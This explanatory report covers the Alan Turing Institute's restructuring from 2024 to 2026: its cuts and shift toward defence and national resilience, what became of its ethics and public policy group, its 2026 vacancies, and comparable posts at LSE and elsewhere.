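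Jean Innes, chief executive since 2023, then reviewed more than 100 research projects. The institute closed, spun out or completed 78 of them, according to its annual report for 2024-25, so that total overstates the cuts. Innes wrote that ending a project was "no reflection on the quality of the work". By the end of March 2025 the institute had given some staff notice of compulsory redundancy, and during 2025 it told about 50 that their jobs were at risk.

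In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Douglas Gurr, that the institute's "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented" to support defence and the UK's own AI capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Gurr and Innes agreed to do more defence work, Times Higher Education reported. They also promised to continue environment and healthcare work where it suited the government's missions and their private and philanthropic funders, but that promise did not cover ethics or public policy.

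Some staff had complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and internal culture, and the regulator opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, after what The Guardian's *Head of UK’s beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) called a "staff revolt".

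The day before, a member of the House of Lords had asked the government about the "potential closure" of the public policy programme, which the departure of both its co-directors seemed to suggest. The member also asked how closure would affect the institute's charitable mission. Lord Vallance, the minister who replied on 19 September, said the institute was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects. He added that the institute was independent and was handling the consultations internally, and that the government would continue to ensure value for money. His full answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), neither confirms nor denies a closure and does not address the charitable mission.

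Gurr and other executives were allegedly blunter in private, telling staff at a meeting after Innes resigned that digital society and policy did not interest ministers, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). The account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the July promise.

### The argument over the change

Critics of the institute said it had missed major advances in AI and spread itself too thinly. Chalmers (2025), writing on the website UnHerd, blamed the way British governments design institutions. He argued that the government of 2010-15 had handed science policy to universities, research councils and other vested interests when it should have invested in critical capabilities. Innes accepted part of the criticism, describing the need to focus as the crucial lesson of the institute's first ten years.

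One employee, who had consulted colleagues, told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute because AI is useful in so many fields. The same employee said that board members and executives who had been in post for years should go too. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, did not object to defence work itself, but he called making it almost the institute's only work a "perversion" of the original mission. He said the country needed a body that could give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI.

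The government replied that the institute relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for ministers to have some input. That is a reasonable argument for giving them a say in its priorities.

The complaint about missed advances has little to do with the ethics group. Writing guidance for councils does not stop anyone else from building better models, and since much of the group's work had separate funding, closing it would release only a little of the core grant. The complaint that the institute spread itself too thinly is harder to dismiss. Kyle wanted research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do. The group had a fair claim to meet that test, since few companies would write free workbooks teaching civil servants when to abandon an AI project. But the London School of Economics (LSE) has since hired several people from the public policy programme to do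 related work, which suggests that a university can do at least part of it.

### Resilience, security and defence

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a cabinet reshuffle in September 2025, but the institute kept to the course he had set. Its board asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, how it could best support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence. In October, "after a raft of resignations" (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*), the institute launched a new research programme covering defence, health and the environment. It included a new project to protect energy, transport and other essential systems from cyberattack.

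UKRI wanted an even narrower focus. In April 2026 it published an independent midterm review, in which the panel praised the institute's science and its people but found that "overall strategic alignment and value for money are not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. It also wanted clearer priorities, outside scientific advice and an agreed way to measure value for money. UKRI said it would help the institute write a plan by September 2026, and that independent assessors would then examine the plan.

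George Williamson, the new chief executive, was due to start in May 2026, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. He previously ran the government unit that builds gadgets for UK spy agencies. In October he said the institute would focus mainly on "national resilience", from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation backed by foreign states (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also wants the UK to have some AI that other countries cannot switch off, and suggested the institute could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

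Some of this could interest an ethics researcher. Williamson objects to relying solely on systems that the UK cannot inspect or control, and David Leslie also asked for systems that people can inspect and override in his 2019 guidance. But Leslie was mainly concerned with a citizen's right to understand and challenge a decision, whereas Williamson is concerned with the country's security. Williamson would probably also give little support to anyone hoping to study the risk of human extinction from AI, as he said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote.

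On 17 November 2026 the institute published *Securing Resilience for the Age of AI*, a research agenda with five goals for national resilience. According to Retail Times' *UK needs new AI capabilities* (2026), Williamson was to warn at the launch that climate shocks, geopolitical instability and new technology could cause failures that spread faster than institutions can respond.

By the end of the month the institute's own position looked safer. Some critics had earlier called for it to be wound down, but a review, probably the independent assessment that UKRI had promised, found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The core grant runs until March 2029, so the institute will probably continue to employ researchers, but progress towards a security mission does not make it more likely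 to hire ethicists.

### What became of the ethics group

Before its directors left, the public policy programme grew from a staff of seven in 2019 to more than 55 full-time researchers, and it worked with over 100 public bodies (LSE, 2025). LSE announced in September 2025 that it had appointed Cosmina Dorobantu, and later gave the dates of Helen Margetts's directorship as 2018 to 2025.

The ethics group survived the first round of cuts. In July 2025 QuantIC still listed Mhairi Aitken as a Senior Ethics Fellow in the public policy programme. A 2025 speaker biography from SXSW London, a technology and arts festival, described Leslie as Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. His profile at Queen Mary University of London gives him the same title but is undated, so it is weak evidence that he holds the post today.

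The institute's annual report, which its trustees approved in December 2025, describes a "developing" function called Digital Society & Policy. It was meant to respond to problems as government and society raised them, and to bring in outside experts. This resembles the public policy programme's early role as a go-between. Such a function could still produce ethics research, but it would need far fewer salaried staff than that programme had. The trustees had also received an outside review of the Digital Society and Policy programme. The institute's science executives at the time included directors for defence, environment, sustainability, health and fundamental research, but nobody for policy or ethics.

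More people left the programme in the following months. LSE (2026) announced in March that it had hired Florian Ostmann, who had directed the neighbouring AI governance team, and Chris Thomas, a senior research associate. The ethics group has now lost the programme's founders and at least two of its nearest colleagues, and the institute's funder no longer wants a broad mission. Ostmann and Thomas worked in a different team, so their departures do not prove that the ethics group closed. Asking Leslie would be the simplest way to find out what remains of it.

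### Jobs the institute advertised in 2026

In late October 2026 the institute had nine vacancies. The table shows six of them, from The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, and a summer post at CETaS, the institute's policy research centre on national security. All seven have now closed.

| Post | Area | Contract | Salary | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling | Fundamental research | Permanent | £96,000–£115,000 | 22 November |
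| Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems | Fundamental research | Permanent | £96,000–£115,000 | 20 November |
| Research Associate, FAIR | Legacy projects | Fixed term | | 18 November |
| Senior Applied Engineer | Defence | Permanent | £57,000–£69,000 | 1 November |
| Senior Data Engineer | Defence | Permanent | £57,000–£69,000 | 1 November |
| Applied Engineer | Defence | Permanent | £46,000–£57,000 | 1 November |
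| Research Associate, CETaS | Defence | 1 year | £45,000–£50,000 | 20 August |

The FAIR post comes closest to the ethics group's old work. FAIR is a collaboration with industry on how financial firms can adopt AI they can trust, and it includes designing and testing checks of a system's robustness. The institute listed the job under "Legacy Projects", which suggests it is finishing work it has already agreed to do, so applicants may want to ask when the funding ends.

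The standard text of the institute's autumn adverts listed its main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Policy and ethics were not on the list, and neither was health, which had been one of the main themes a year earlier.

Engineers also got better terms. The defence programme offered an applied engineer a permanent job, while a CETaS associate with a similar starting salary got a one-year contract. Another fixed-term job that summer, under "Legacy Projects", paid £45,505 to £51,465, which is exactly the 2024 research associate range plus the 3 per cent rise that all staff received in April 2025. With the same rise, an Ethics Fellow would now earn about £56,800 to £58,500, if the institute still offered such a post.

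### Ethics work in defence and security

CETaS is now the part of the institute most likely to hire someone with a background in AI ethics. Its staff include specialists in law and ethics, and it advises the security services on the responsible use of AI and studies what the public thinks. In its summer advert, the institute wanted an associate to work on several projects at once, write public reports, check other researchers' drafts, help run conferences, advise policymakers and help find new funding.

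The academic requirements were lower than in the ethics group. Applicants needed a degree in a related subject or equivalent professional experience, and strong experience of research on technology and security. They did not need a doctorate. The institute was willing to consider a four-day week and to extend the contract after the first year.

The security rules will exclude some people. The associate had to live in the UK and be eligible for Security Check clearance, a level of UK government vetting. By applying, candidates agreed that the institute could pass their name, date of birth and home address to government security bodies for an initial check. Many jobs in the wider defence programme need higher clearance, which typically requires five to ten years of continuous residence in the UK or another NATO country. A candidate's present or past nationalities, place of birth and foreign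 connections can also rule them out. Foreign researchers should check these rules before starting an application.

Independence is also a concern. The institute's defence partners include the Ministry of Defence and two intelligence agencies, GCHQ and MI5. A CETaS researcher can publish, and may influence decisions that few outside academics hear about, but would probably find it harder to tell a partner not to build a system at all. The ethics group could say that to a council more easily, because the council was not paying its salaries.

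The institute has also hired for ethics inside the defence programme. The digital ethics fellowship it advertised there in March 2024 paid more than the CETaS post does now.

### Other fellowships with similar names

Most results of a job search for "Turing fellow" will not be jobs in the ethics group. Unlike the institute's salaried Ethics Fellows, a Turing AI Fellow holds a research award from UKRI, usually at a university. In November 2026 UKRI announced 20 of these awards, with more than £39 million in government funding, or roughly £2 million each. Seventeen went to experts in other disciplines who will use AI in their research, and three were meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK. One of the new fellows, Neil Cummins of LSE, will use AI to study more than a million handwritten wills. The awards suit established researchers with their own project, so someone who has just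 finished a doctorate in ethics is unlikely to win one.

Meta and the institute also back a fellowship that places AI experts in government in 2026. The fellows use open-source AI tools to improve public services at lower cost. This is mainly a job for people who build software, and it involves a technology company's money, which the public policy programme's research did not.

### Similar work elsewhere in the UK

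LSE is the clearest successor to the public policy programme. Margetts now directs its Data Science Institute and is turning it into a Global Institute for Technology and Society, with Dorobantu as co-director, according to LSE (2026). Thomas's post there, Policy Fellow, is the nearest match to the group's old jobs. He and Ostmann, a Distinguished Policy Fellow, are expanding the work on AI governance and on training policymakers. They run an annual forum on AI and the social sciences and produce the accompanying report. LSE did not publish the pay or contract length for either post. The institute will probably need junior researchers too as it expands, and applicants from the Turing would already know the people in charge.

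The Ada Lovelace Institute, which hired Cami Rincon from the Turing, does research closer to the ethics group's subject. For someone who would rather write guidance than study it, the Government Digital Service's Responsible Data and AI Team now does some of that work inside government.
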